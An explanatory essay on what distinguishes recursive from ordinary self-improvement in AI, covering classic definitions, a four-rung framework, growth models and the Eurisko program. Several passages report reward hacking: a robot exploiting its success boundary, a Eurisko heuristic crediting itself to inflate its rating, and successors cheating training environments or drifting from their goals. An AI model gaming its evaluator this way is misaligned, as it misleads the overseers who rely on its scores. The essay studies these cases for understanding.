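# Improvement of the improver: what separates recursive from ordinary self-improvement

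## What separates getting better from getting better at improving?

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves its own ability to make improvements, so that each gain can help produce the next. The idea dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good and others speculated about machines that design better machines. Software that gets better through its own activity has since become ordinary. Language models revise their drafts and train on their own solutions, and some systems built around them edit their own code. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished the recursive kind by requiring that a system "gets better at getting better". Applying that phrase to a real system requires terms for the part that got better and the part that did the improving.

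### The parts of an improving system

A program that fixes bugs in other software can be built around a language model, which produces text and computer code. Ordinary code around the model passes it bug reports, lets it open files and run commands, and stores its notes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this code the harness. The model and harness together make up the *agent*, the part of the system that does the task.

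The *improver* is the procedure that proposes changes to the agent, tests them and installs those that pass. It can be a few lines of code that add a note to a file after every success, or a second language model with instructions to rewrite the harness. The *evaluator* is the test or measure that determines which changes the system keeps. For the bug fixer, this is the set of automated tests that the repaired program has to pass. "Better" always means better according to the evaluator, which can be wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a robot whose evaluator counted a reach as successful inside a spherical boundary. The robot learned to stop exactly on the surface of the sphere. Changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed its intended task in 123 rounds.

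A *retained change* is one that the system keeps and uses in later rounds of improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, suggests checking for one by resetting the context and the environment, starting an independent attempt, and seeing what remains. The *fixed part* is whatever the system cannot change. In a bug fixer, it often includes the language model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the test suite and the interpreter that runs the code.

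Agent and improver are roles, and one piece of software can play both. Han and colleagues point out that a robot's learned model of its surroundings is part of the agent when it plans the next movement, and part of the improver when it generates practice data for training. Similarly, the language model in a bug fixer plays both roles if it writes the patches and also proposes changes to the harness.

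### Four rungs

Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever a user leaves the date field empty. On rung 1, the agent writes a patch, runs the tests, and uses the failures to revise the patch until every test passes. This improves the patch but leaves the agent's model, notes and instructions unchanged, so if a billing program crashes on an empty amount the next morning, the agent is no better prepared to fix it.

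Extra computation does not change this. An agent that drafts fifty patches and submits the best one may well fix more bugs than an agent that drafts one. But Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that the agent may have to repeat the same search for the next query, because by default it keeps nothing reusable. Rung 1 also depends heavily on the evaluator. Chen, Wang and Qu review findings that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their attempts sometimes make an answer worse. Bug fixing suits the method because the tests provide that feedback.

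On rung 2 the system keeps what it learns from its repairs. After the calendar repair, it writes down a recipe for crashes caused by an empty field: check for the empty value at the point of entry and add a test for it. It tries the recipe on three older bugs of the same kind and stores it because it works. Or it collects its successful patches and retrains the language model on them. Either way the agent has changed, and the gain carries over to later bugs until something replaces it. The procedure for obtaining recipes stays the same, including when to write one, how many old bugs to try it on, and what score it needs.

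Luo, Bai and colleagues make this point about self-training in general in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026). In STaR, a method from 2022, a language model trains on its own worked solutions that reached the right answer. Each round generates data that helps the next learner, but the routine for generating, filtering and training stays the same. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also caution that keeping a change doesn't prove the change is good. For example, a recipe from calendar code may mislead the agent in a program where an empty field is legitimate.

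Rung 3 changes how the system looks for recipes. For example, the system might previously have written one recipe after each successful repair, about the bug it had just fixed. Now it sorts the last hundred failures by cause, starts with the most common cause, drafts several competing recipes and tests each on old bugs. The search procedure is part of the improver, so this is a *meta-level change*, a change to the improver rather than to the agent. Right after the switch, the agent fixes bugs exactly as well as it did before. The benefit comes from the recipes the new search finds, and it lasts as long as the system keeps searching this way.

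On rung 3, the method for picking the new search is still fixed. It might be a rule, written by engineers, to run two search procedures side by side once a month and adopt the one whose recipes fixed more bugs. Luo and colleagues discuss a real case, Eureka, in which a language model uses training results to rewrite the reward code, the formula that scores a simulated robot's attempts during training. This changes how the robot learns, but the outer search that generates and compares reward formulas stays the same.

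On rung 4, the system can change the monthly rule. It finds from its records that comparing two search procedures on different bugs is a poor test, since one batch may have been easier. It rewrites the rule so that both candidates face the same bugs and new candidates build on the record of which earlier ones failed and why. This change affects the agent indirectly. A better rule picks better search procedures, which find better recipes, so the effect extends to every later choice of a search procedure and to everything the chosen procedures find.

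Even here, the system may be unable to change its language model, its tests, its interpreter, or the routine it used to revise its rule. For example, DERL, a system for text-based and mathematical reasoning tasks, trains the component that proposes reward formulas on how well its earlier proposals worked. Luo and colleagues note that the rule for training this component stays the same throughout.

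More time on a lower rung does not move a system to a higher one. Luo and colleagues use the example of a robot that learns to grip objects under a fixed penalty for letting them slip. Practice improves its grip but never revises the penalty. The kind of material being changed does not determine the rung either. An agent that edits program code may be editing a tool it uses on bugs, which changes the agent, or the code that searches for recipes, which changes the improver. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) considers a coding agent that rewrites its own orchestration code (the program that sequences its steps), and judges whether the rewriting is recursive by its effect on later updates.

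### The line in notation

Write A(t) for the agent after t rounds of improvement and I for the improver. *Ordinary self-improvement* is then

A(t+1) = I(A(t))

with the same I in every round. The agent that comes out of one round goes into the next, so gains can pile up, and a bug fixer with 400 good recipes will beat the same bug fixer with 40. But the procedure that looks for the 401st recipe is the one that looked for the 41st. In the recursive case the improver has a round number too:

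A(t+1) = Iₜ(A(t)), Iₜ₊₁ = R(Iₜ)

Here R stands for whatever revises the improver. R is constant on rung 3, while on rung 4 it changes as well. These formulas simplify a pair from Han and colleagues, who also include the experience the system gathers in each round. A similar definition in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) adds a limited budget. Both additions matter for comparing two improvers, since the later one may win merely because it had more data or computing time.

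Recursive self-improvement requires I to get better as well as change, and an improver that the system can edit is not necessarily a more effective one. The definition in *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires each updated procedure to produce a higher-scoring system than its predecessor would have produced from the same starting system and experience, with the same budget. In the bug-fixing case, a new search procedure that finds worse recipes than the old one is still a meta-level change, but it gives no recursive gain.

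It also matters who does the revising. If engineers rewrite the improver every month and get better at it, A improves faster and I improves too, but R is a group of people. Luo and colleagues hold that an outside designer's growing expertise does not make the system recursive, and Yampolskiy classifies improvement by mixed teams of humans and machines as "indirect" recursive improvement.

Retraining on rung 2 makes I less constant than it looks. If one language model both writes the patches and proposes the recipes, training it on successful patches may also improve its proposals, even though the search procedure has not changed. Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which a model judges its own outputs and trains on those judgments, is a published example of the same overlap. Luo and colleagues observe that the judge changes with training because it is the model, while the judging instructions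 and the training routine stay the same. Whether such a system has a fixed improver depends on whether the improver includes the model or only the procedure around it.

### Why the line falls at the improver

The main reason is that a fixed improver limits what the agent can reach. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a limit on effectiveness, since a system whose procedure for producing and selecting changes stays the same can gain only as much as that procedure can deliver. Suppose the bug fixer's improver can write only recipes for missing values, and that a third of all bugs come from missing values. The agent will get very good at fixing that third, but another thousand rounds will teach it nothing about timing errors, where two parts of a program act in the wrong order. Once the improver can write recipes for timing errors as well, every later round can also help the agent fix those.

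Tasks also change. Zhou and colleagues point out that designers build an improvement procedure around particular tasks, so people usually have to re-engineer it when new tasks arrive. If a bug fixer moves from web pages to the software inside car brakes, one test may take an hour instead of a second, which makes a search that tries every recipe on a hundred old bugs too slow to use. Either engineers or the system itself must then design another search.

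Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and is run on its own source code. He supposes that the first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent. After a few more passes it reaches a fixed point, with nothing left to gain, because its means of optimising have not improved, even though it has been working on itself. He rules out hardware purchases for a similar reason. A system that buys more memory runs better without becoming better at improving itself, whereas one that engineered a faster type of memory would meet his definition.

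An improved improver does not necessarily speed up progress, because the remaining improvements may become harder to find as fast as the improver gets better at finding them. Whether they do is a separate and partly empirical question.

### One phrase for many things

People now use "recursive self-improvement" for much more than the recursive case of the formula. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the phrase "very inclusively", whether humans still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and whether an AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. The programmer Willison (2026) uses it to mean AI systems helping to train their successors. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the term's sudden popularity to a report on AI-assisted coding, in which the AI company Anthropic described how much of its code its own model, Claude, now writes. In research on software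 agents, according to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), the term now covers loops that improve prompts, tools or memory while the language model stays frozen.

Other authors define recursive self-improvement more narrowly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that the improvements of one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, and rejects growing AI participation as sufficient evidence. It does not require a single AI that rewrites itself, since a research arrangement of agents, humans and computers could also meet the condition. Niu and colleagues ask whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement comes about. Many systems labelled as recursive self-improvement would need a closer look under that test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers that use the phrase and found 114 that met their criteria. Of these, 90 described their own loop or system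 as recursive self-improvement, but only 26 claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better.

Where the term should begin in this range depends on two questions. One is how many rungs a definition should include. A lasting change on rung 3 might be enough, or the system might also have to change the procedure that made the change. If it does, it is fair to ask why the definition should stop at four rungs.

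The other question is how much *self-reference* to require, meaning how much of its own code the improver must be able to improve. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which an AI builds a successor, from a "hard" kind, in which it modifies itself, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. A strict definition would require the system to be able to rewrite every part of itself. A looser one would accept a retained change to the improver even if the system could not change the language model or the tests. Yampolskiy left open whether some code, such as the system's goals or the module that verifies changes, must stay unchanged from one generation to the next, and compared such code to the DNA sequences that related species share.

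## What did the classic definitions ask for?

The classic definitions of recursive self-improvement differed in what they required. Some required the improver in each round to be better at improving than the one before it. Others required the system to work on itself and rewrite the algorithm it runs on. A system can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, a machine could design a better designer without changing itself, while some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection but never get better at anything.

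### Machines that build better machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make.

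The philosopher Chalmers (2010) spelled out the steps in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than they are and therefore better at designing machines. M1 can then design a machine more intelligent than the best one people could design. Because people designed M1, it can design a machine, M2, that is more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to M2 and each of its successors. Forethought also treats this repetition as implicit in Good's argument.

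Good's sequence doesn't require a machine to modify its own code. M2 can be an entirely new design on different hardware while M1 stays exactly as people built it, so the improvement is in the line of machines. The sequence still reaches rung 4. M1 is the improver in one round and M2 in the next, and because each improver designs the next one, the procedure that produces improvers changes too. In the notation Iₜ₊₁ = R(Iₜ), R is Iₜ designing its successor.

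The mathematician John von Neumann described something similar for automata, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes alongside Good's. Von Neumann thought that the process by which automata build other automata degenerates below a critical size, but that above it each automaton can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He too was writing about making new machines, which could leave the old ones unchanged.

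Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is a system at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

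It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for premise 1 and decades for each of the other steps. He also adds "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or unwillingness.

He calls premise 1 the equivalence premise and gives two arguments for it. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

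Premise 2, the extension premise, depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers asks whether the method is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not make the children more intelligent. Similarly, emulating a brain more faithfully only gives a closer copy of the same brain beyond some point. Machine learning should be extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. At this stage, humans still do most of the improving.

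Good's argument appears in premise 3, the amplification premise. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. He defines δ as the difference in intelligence between them, and counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. He then argues by induction that, absent defeaters, each AIₙ will create an AIₙ₊₁ significantly more intelligent than itself. Enough of these steps lead to AI++.

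The induction relies on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption and names several ways it could be false. There may be an upper limit on intelligence, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

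The example of diminishing returns shows that a capacity definition can be met even when the proportionality thesis is false. If the gains halve each time, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started, however many generations follow. Yet each generation can still build something its predecessor could not, so the next improver is always better, as a capacity definition requires. The proportionality thesis concerns how much better the next improver must be, which the rungs do not measure.

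Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still finds proportionality plausible. He argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human seems small next to the difference between what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance". This intuition about two humans is thin support for a claim about a long series of machines. However, he requires the thesis to hold only for some type of system that people can create, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach AI++.

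He also restates the argument without the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that it names a single thing. Take some capacity, such as programming ability, and write G(x) for how much of it system x has. Write G′(x) for the highest G among all the systems that x could create. The capacity is *self-amplifying* if two things hold. People must be able to create a system with more of it than they have themselves, and whenever system a has more of it than system b, then from that point on

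G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

In words, a system with 10 per cent more programming ability can create systems with at least 10 per cent more programming ability. Suppose people are system 0, and the best system they can build, system 1, has δ times their ability. System 1 can then create a system 2 with at least δ times its own ability, and so on. If δ is 1.1, ability increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, grow along with G only if they correlate with it, and Chalmers regards the strength of those correlations as an open question.

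By this measure, the bug fixer with a fixed improver has no self-amplifying capacity, because extra recipes do not help it write the next one. Rung 3 does not meet the condition either, because a better search for recipes does not make the engineers' monthly rule better at choosing searches. The condition holds only when whatever has improved also does the next round of improving, as on rung 4 or in a line of successors like Good's.

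The capacity definitions concern what a system could do, whereas a retained change must have already happened. Chalmers points out that an AI+ might be disinclined to create successors, perhaps because its designers made it so or because it concludes that successors would be against its interests, but it would still have the capacity. The capacity definitions also don't count speed. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a machine that merely runs faster is no more intelligent. Similarly, Yampolskiy doesn't count extra memory as recursive improvement.

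Capacity definitions set no minimum level of ability for starting the process. Chalmers allows that a system far below human level could start it, if it could design something significantly better than itself. His theoretical example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code, though nobody had implemented it at the time. He sets aside evolution, in which less intelligent creatures have given rise to more intelligent ones, because he has a more direct kind of creation in mind.

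### Programs that work on themselves

Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that, to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of "its own problem-solving process" and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. With a model of its own workings, it could apply its problem-solving power to improving itself. Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do this, but he thought the programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves.

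Minsky's program works on itself and needs to know something about itself, whereas Good's machine needs to be good at design and can design anything. Minsky also requires an evaluator, since a program that could not recognise an improvement could not choose among its own changes. In a sentence that Yampolskiy quotes from the same discussion, Minsky expects a rapid evolutionary process to follow when the machine improves "both itself and its model of itself".

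The two halves of that phrase belong on different rungs. Suppose the bug fixer keeps records of its failed repairs and notices that it usually fails after opening only the first file named in a bug report. It starts opening three files, and more of its repairs pass. This improves the agent, so it belongs on rung 2. Later it finds that the records were misleading, because many of those failures happened when it ran out of time, and it changes how it diagnoses its failures. Diagnosis is part of how it finds improvements, so this is a meta-level change and belongs on rung 3. Minsky does not say whether the program must also revise the way it revises its self-model, so his wording does not require rung 4.

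Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, set a stricter condition in a series of blog posts in late 2008. He was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance, and he wanted to distinguish recursion from other things that speed up progress. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes three of them. In a *cascade*, one development leads to a different one, as farming led to trade, trade to debt records, and debt records to writing. In a *cycle*, the output of a repeatable process becomes its input, as in a nuclear pile, where neutrons from one split atom split others. An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did.

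All of these have happened in human history without anyone redesigning a brain. Recursion, in Yudkowsky's sense, begins with such a redesign. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a discussion thread about his post of 1 December 2008, summarises the idea as taking a process that is good at developing other processes and turning it "on itself".

To define what "itself" covers, Yudkowsky divided the causes of any achievement into levels. When an engineer designs a bridge, the bridge is at the object level. The engineer's knowledge, such as the theory of gravity, is one level below, followed by metaknowledge, such as the scientific method, which people use to get more knowledge. The cognitive level comes next and consists of the algorithms that the engineer's brain runs. The metacognitive level, at the bottom, is the process that produced those algorithms, which for humans is natural selection.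 Bridges and theories do not directly feed back into natural selection, so people's brains stay much the same however much they learn.

An AI could close that gap. If someone asks an AI to write a chess program, the result is an ordinary product at the object level. If someone instead asks for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory uses the old one, the task looks the same and the AI solves it with the same skills. But when the AI installs the new algorithm in itself, it does the job that natural selection did for the engineer, and its object level and metacognitive level merge.

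Yudkowsky's levels and the four rungs measure different things. When scientists adopted controlled experiments, they changed how they search for knowledge, which is a rung 3 change. When they revise their standards for judging methods, they change the procedure that changes the search, which is a rung 4 change. Neither is recursive in Yudkowsky's sense, because the scientists' brains stay the same. On a strict reading, the same holds for a bug fixer that rewrites its search procedure and its rule for choosing search procedures while its language model stays frozen, since the model is the nearest thing it has to a brain. Yudkowsky's condition is therefore stricter than rung 4, because it also requires the rewriting to reach the algorithms that do the thinking.

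Hanson questioned this restriction at the time. He observed that many innovations widen the range of things people can deliberately change, and asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Yudkowsky answered that inventing agriculture and rewriting one's own source code are different enough to need separate names, and that people must distinguish them before they can sensibly argue about whether their effects are similar. That is a good reason to have two terms, but it does not settle which kind of change should be called recursive self-improvement.

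Yudkowsky also requires more than rewriting. Like Yampolskiy, he excludes a program that only makes its own code run faster. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a 1980s program, could modify even the rules it used to modify its rules. Yudkowsky considered it recursive in an important sense, though it ran out of improvements. His definition belongs to the structure family but also includes a condition about capacity.

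### "Better at getting better"

Yampolskiy's phrase for recursive self-improvement sounds like a pure capacity definition, but the classes he builds around it are closer to Yudkowsky's.

He divides software that changes itself into three types. Self-modification alters the code without improving it, as a virus does when it disguises itself. Weak self-improvement tunes a program without changing its basic approach, for example by using a genetic algorithm to find better settings, and the returns soon diminish. Strong, or recursive, self-improvement can repeatedly replace the original algorithm with a completely different one, and each version must be better than the original at optimising later versions.

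The phrase alone would include systems on rung 3. A bug fixer whose new search procedure finds better recipes has got better at getting better, even if engineers wrote the rule that installed the search. Yampolskiy's strong class excludes it. He puts "learning to learn", in which software selects or adjusts a learning algorithm, in the weak class, and borrows Yudkowsky's description of such cases as non-recursive, because one component optimises another. Strong self-improvement begins when the optimised component becomes the optimiser, which is the rung 4 condition that Chalmers's argument also depends on.

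Yampolskiy goes further than Chalmers on the expected results, writing that researchers theorise that a truly recursive system would not have diminishing returns and that its improvements would become more substantial over time. If this were part of the definition, nobody could call a system recursive until they had watched its improvements keep growing. But elsewhere in the same paper he says that the most trivial recursive system might manage only one fundamental improvement, and that an upper bound might limit every such system to a finite number. In 2015 he knew of no working recursive system of any kind.

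Yampolskiy contrasts direct recursion, in which the system itself makes all the modifications, with "indirect" recursion, in which mixed teams of humans and machines make them. He thought a limited version of the indirect kind was already under way, since computer scientists were using steadily improving software tools to write better AI. He hesitated to call this self-improvement because the scientists "remain unenhanced". The inventor Douglas Engelbart had imagined a similar loop, in which a team builds tools that help it build better tools.

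Good and Chalmers have less reason to hesitate over mixed teams of people and software, because a capacity definition depends on how good the next design will be. A team can become a better designer even if half its members never change, and Chalmers's sequence starts with a human creator. A structural definition depends on which part of the team rewrote which other part, and in a mixed team the people have usually rewritten the software without being rewritten themselves.

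Yampolskiy also raised a problem with the word "self". If a system replaces most of its source code from one generation to the next, little of the original remains for "self" to refer to. He suggested reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", and describing such a system as one that tries to create a different system better at achieving the same goals. That is almost Good's machine. For example, a program that copies its code, edits the copy, starts it and shuts itself down could be described as either rewriting itself or building a successor.

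### Has the term drifted?

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen complains that people now use the term whenever AI automates AI research. His example is OpenAI, which has named recursive self-improvement as its goal and projected hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. He thinks the term originally meant what Yudkowsky meant by it in 2008, an AI "rewriting your own source code in RAM", and that the looser use hides differences in what is likely to happen.

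Lermen sees the main difference as self-transparency, meaning that the system understands how it works. He imagines a model that realises its working memory is too small for research and directly enlarges it. Today's AI systems have no special insight into their own workings. An AI doing research may be able to tell that its memory or coherence is poor, as an outside engineer could, without knowing what to change. So it would probably curate data, tune parameters, and build better training environments, as human researchers do.

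As a claim about the idea, the complaint has the history backwards. Good's machine designs other machines, and no version of his argument requires it to understand or edit itself. Yampolskiy dates the paper to 1966, the year of Minsky's article, but *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* carries a 1965 copyright. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) finds Good describing the process as early as 1959. The capacity sense therefore predates Yudkowsky's posts by more than four decades. The structural sense is also old, since Minsky was already asking for a program with a model of its own workings.

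Lermen has a better case about the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which is newer than the idea. Forethought credits it to a 2001 work by Yudkowsky. But Lermen's evidence for the narrow meaning is mixed. He cites the LessWrong wiki, which defines the term as improving "one's own ability of making self-improvements". That definition is about capacity and does not mention source code. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky himself calls the point at which AIs become able to do AI theory "a watershed moment", and an AI could do AI theory without being able to read its own workings. Later philosophy also uses the phrase broadly. *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes perhaps the best-known form of the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement.

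Lermen's practical point does not depend on which meaning came first. He expects a system that understands and edits itself to go through very fast feedback loops, which would make a sudden takeoff very likely. It might also understand how its preferences are encoded, which would give it a better chance of keeping its goals intact. Automated researchers working on a system they do not understand would get slower feedback. Each generation would have to give its successor the right goals, and the goals could drift a little further each time. A new generation might also learn to cheat in training environments that a less capable generation had built for it.

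Most of these consequences follow from understanding, which does not always go together with self-editing. A system that retrains its own weights by trial and error may have no idea why the new weights work better. A system that designs a successor from scratch, on principles it fully understands, never edits itself but could still have the advantages that Lermen describes. His concern is therefore with transparent systems, whether they rewrite themselves or build replacements, and "recursive self-improvement" has never meant quite that.

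Lermen thinks automated research would speed up AI development substantially despite the missing transparency, because each generation of AI would be better at AI research than the one before. He treats this capacity condition as sufficient reason to expect rapid progress.

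## Does improving the improver make progress accelerate?

Improving the improver doesn't always make progress accelerate, because the pace of progress depends both on how fast the improver gets better and on how fast the remaining improvements get harder to find. A common claim, made for example in an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, is that an agent that improves itself gets "a linear succession of improvements", while one that also improves its ability to improve gets exponentially more from each step. Since this doesn't hold in general, a chart of progress isn't enough to tell ordinary from recursive self-improvement.

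### The growth equation

Write C for capability and dC/dt for the speed at which it grows. A simple model of feedback is

dC/dt = k·C^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p sets how much existing capability speeds up further progress, since each doubling of C multiplies the speed by 2^p. At p = 0, the speed is constant and C grows linearly. At p = 0.5, each doubling of C makes progress about 41 per cent faster, so C grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. At p = 1, the speed doubles whenever C does, so C grows exponentially. When p is above 1, the speed more than doubles with each doubling of C, and C reaches infinity in a finite time under the equation.

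The table shows a system that starts with a score of 100 and initially improves at a rate of 10 points per round.

| p | Score at round 10 | Score at round 20 | Score at round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 225 | 400 | 900 |
| 1 | 272 | 739 | 5,460 |
| 1.5 | 400 | infinite | |

No real system reaches infinity, so for p above 1 the equation must stop applying before the date it predicts.

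The Alignment Forum entry also quotes Yudkowsky's expectation that a recursively self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up", because gradual growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. In this equation, exponential growth requires exactly p = 1, but any p between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither flatlines nor blows up. At p = 0.5, the system gains 10 points a round at the start and 20 points a round by round 20, while its percentage growth rate halves.

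A system with p slightly above 1 can also look ordinary for a long time. With the starting values in the table, the score becomes infinite at round 10/(p − 1), which is round 100 if p is 1.1. At round 10 its score is 287, against 272 for plain exponential growth, and a few noisy measurements could easily hide the difference.

A fixed routine that made a program 10 per cent faster in every round would make its speed grow exponentially (p = 1) without the routine ever changing. This contradicts the popular claim that ordinary self-improvement has p = 0 and recursive self-improvement has p = 1. The value of p also depends on the scale. If testers report the logarithm of a score that grows exponentially, the growth becomes linear. If they report the square of a score that grows linearly, p rises from 0 to 0.5. Squaring cannot move p across 1, though, so the threshold at 1 is less sensitive to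 the choice of scale than the label "linear" is.

### Ten rounds of improvement

Suppose the bug fixer starts with a score of 100 and gains 10 points in its first round. If its improver never changes and every round is equally hard, the bug fixer gains 10 points each time and reaches 200 after ten rounds.

If the improver's skill grows by 10 per cent a round, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the score reaches about 259. Each gain is a tenth of the current score, so this is the case p = 1. The table has 272 because the equation compounds continuously instead of once a round.

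Finally, suppose the improver's skill still grows by 10 per cent a round, but each round is 37.5 per cent harder than the one before. Each gain is then 1.1/1.375 = 0.8 times the previous one, so the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on. The score reaches about 145 after ten rounds. The score never passes 150, because the infinite series of gains adds up to 50.

In this last case the improver gets better every round. By the tenth round it is about 2.4 times as skilled as at the start, but the work is about 17.6 times as hard, so it adds only 1.3 points. In a same-start comparison, the tenth improver would add about 24 points to the original agent, where the first added 10. Improving the improver also raises the final result, since a fixed improver facing the same rising difficulty would reach only about 135 after ten rounds and would never reach 137.

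If the difficulty rose by 10 per cent a round instead, this would cancel the improver's progress, and the score would rise by 10 points a round to 200, as it does with an improver that never changes.

### A compiler that compiles itself

The simplest example of diminishing gains is Yampolskiy's optimising compiler, which runs on its own source code. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into a form that computers can run. Yampolskiy supposes a gain of 20 per cent and then one of 3 per cent. If the gains kept shrinking in that ratio, the compiler would never become more than about 24 per cent faster than it was at the start. He compares this to positive feedback systems in chaos theory, which he describes as always ending up in an attractor, a region they cannot leave.

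### Eurisko

The compiler had no way to learn new optimisations. Eurisko, a program that Lenat developed at Stanford from 1976, could learn new rules for improving things, including rules for improving its rules. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat traces the idea to the failure of his earlier program, AM. AM searched for mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code, guided by a set of heuristics (rules of thumb) that it could not extend. It did well until its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The problem had become harder while the heuristics stayed the same, and alterations that had often produced useful concepts from short code seldom did so.

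Lenat's remedy was to let heuristics operate on other heuristics. In one run, a rule led Eurisko to generalise a heuristic that had succeeded many times by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version was no more useful than the old one. Eurisko deleted it, wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and permanently kept a rule against swapping "and" for "or" in such conditions. Keeping that rule changed how the program makes heuristics, so it was a meta-level change.

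Some of what Eurisko learned did help it later. It designed the fleet that won a 1981 national tournament of the war game Traveller. It had learned from simulated battles that, as a general rule, the best design is usually close to an extreme but not at it. When the organisers changed the rules for 1982, this rule helped it quickly find a new kind of ship, and it won again.

However, Lenat did much of the improving himself. He added 146 concepts by hand before Eurisko could work on the game. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he went through its results, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent. According to an article on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, the need to enter concepts and heuristics by hand for every new field severely limited the program and led Lenat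 to start Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge.

Eurisko gained less when it worked on its own methods. It could edit its control code, but Lenat reports that the edits always caused bugs. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics. It found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought that mathematicians might have left little to discover there, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

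Improving heuristics also took a lot of effort. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to invent and test a dozen concepts to find out whether the heuristic is any good. The evaluator could also be exploited. One new heuristic earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually had to put some of the code where the program could not change it.

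Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, concluded that finding new heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected, and stressed the role of how a program represents what it knows. AM's random changes had worked because Lisp, its programming language, has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a definition often gave another sensible definition. Heuristics have no such tie, and their conditions and actions could each fill more than a page. Changing them almost always made them worse.

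Lenat therefore broke heuristics into many small, specialised parts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to succeed again. But Eurisko needed a new type of part for about every seven heuristics it found. In terms of the ten-round example, a good representation slows the rise in difficulty, but the system has to keep extending it as it learns.

Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko eventually ran out of improvements, but a Hacker News commenter quotes him as saying that it "may still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". That judgement predates agents built on language models. If he was right on both points, the best example at the time of a program improving its own improver had stalled.

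### When the feedback sustains itself

Two papers from 2026 replace the single exponent p with quantities that researchers could in principle measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses A for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability. It defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as a rise in the percentage growth rate of A as A rises, while outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power stay fixed. This is equivalent to p > 1 for A.

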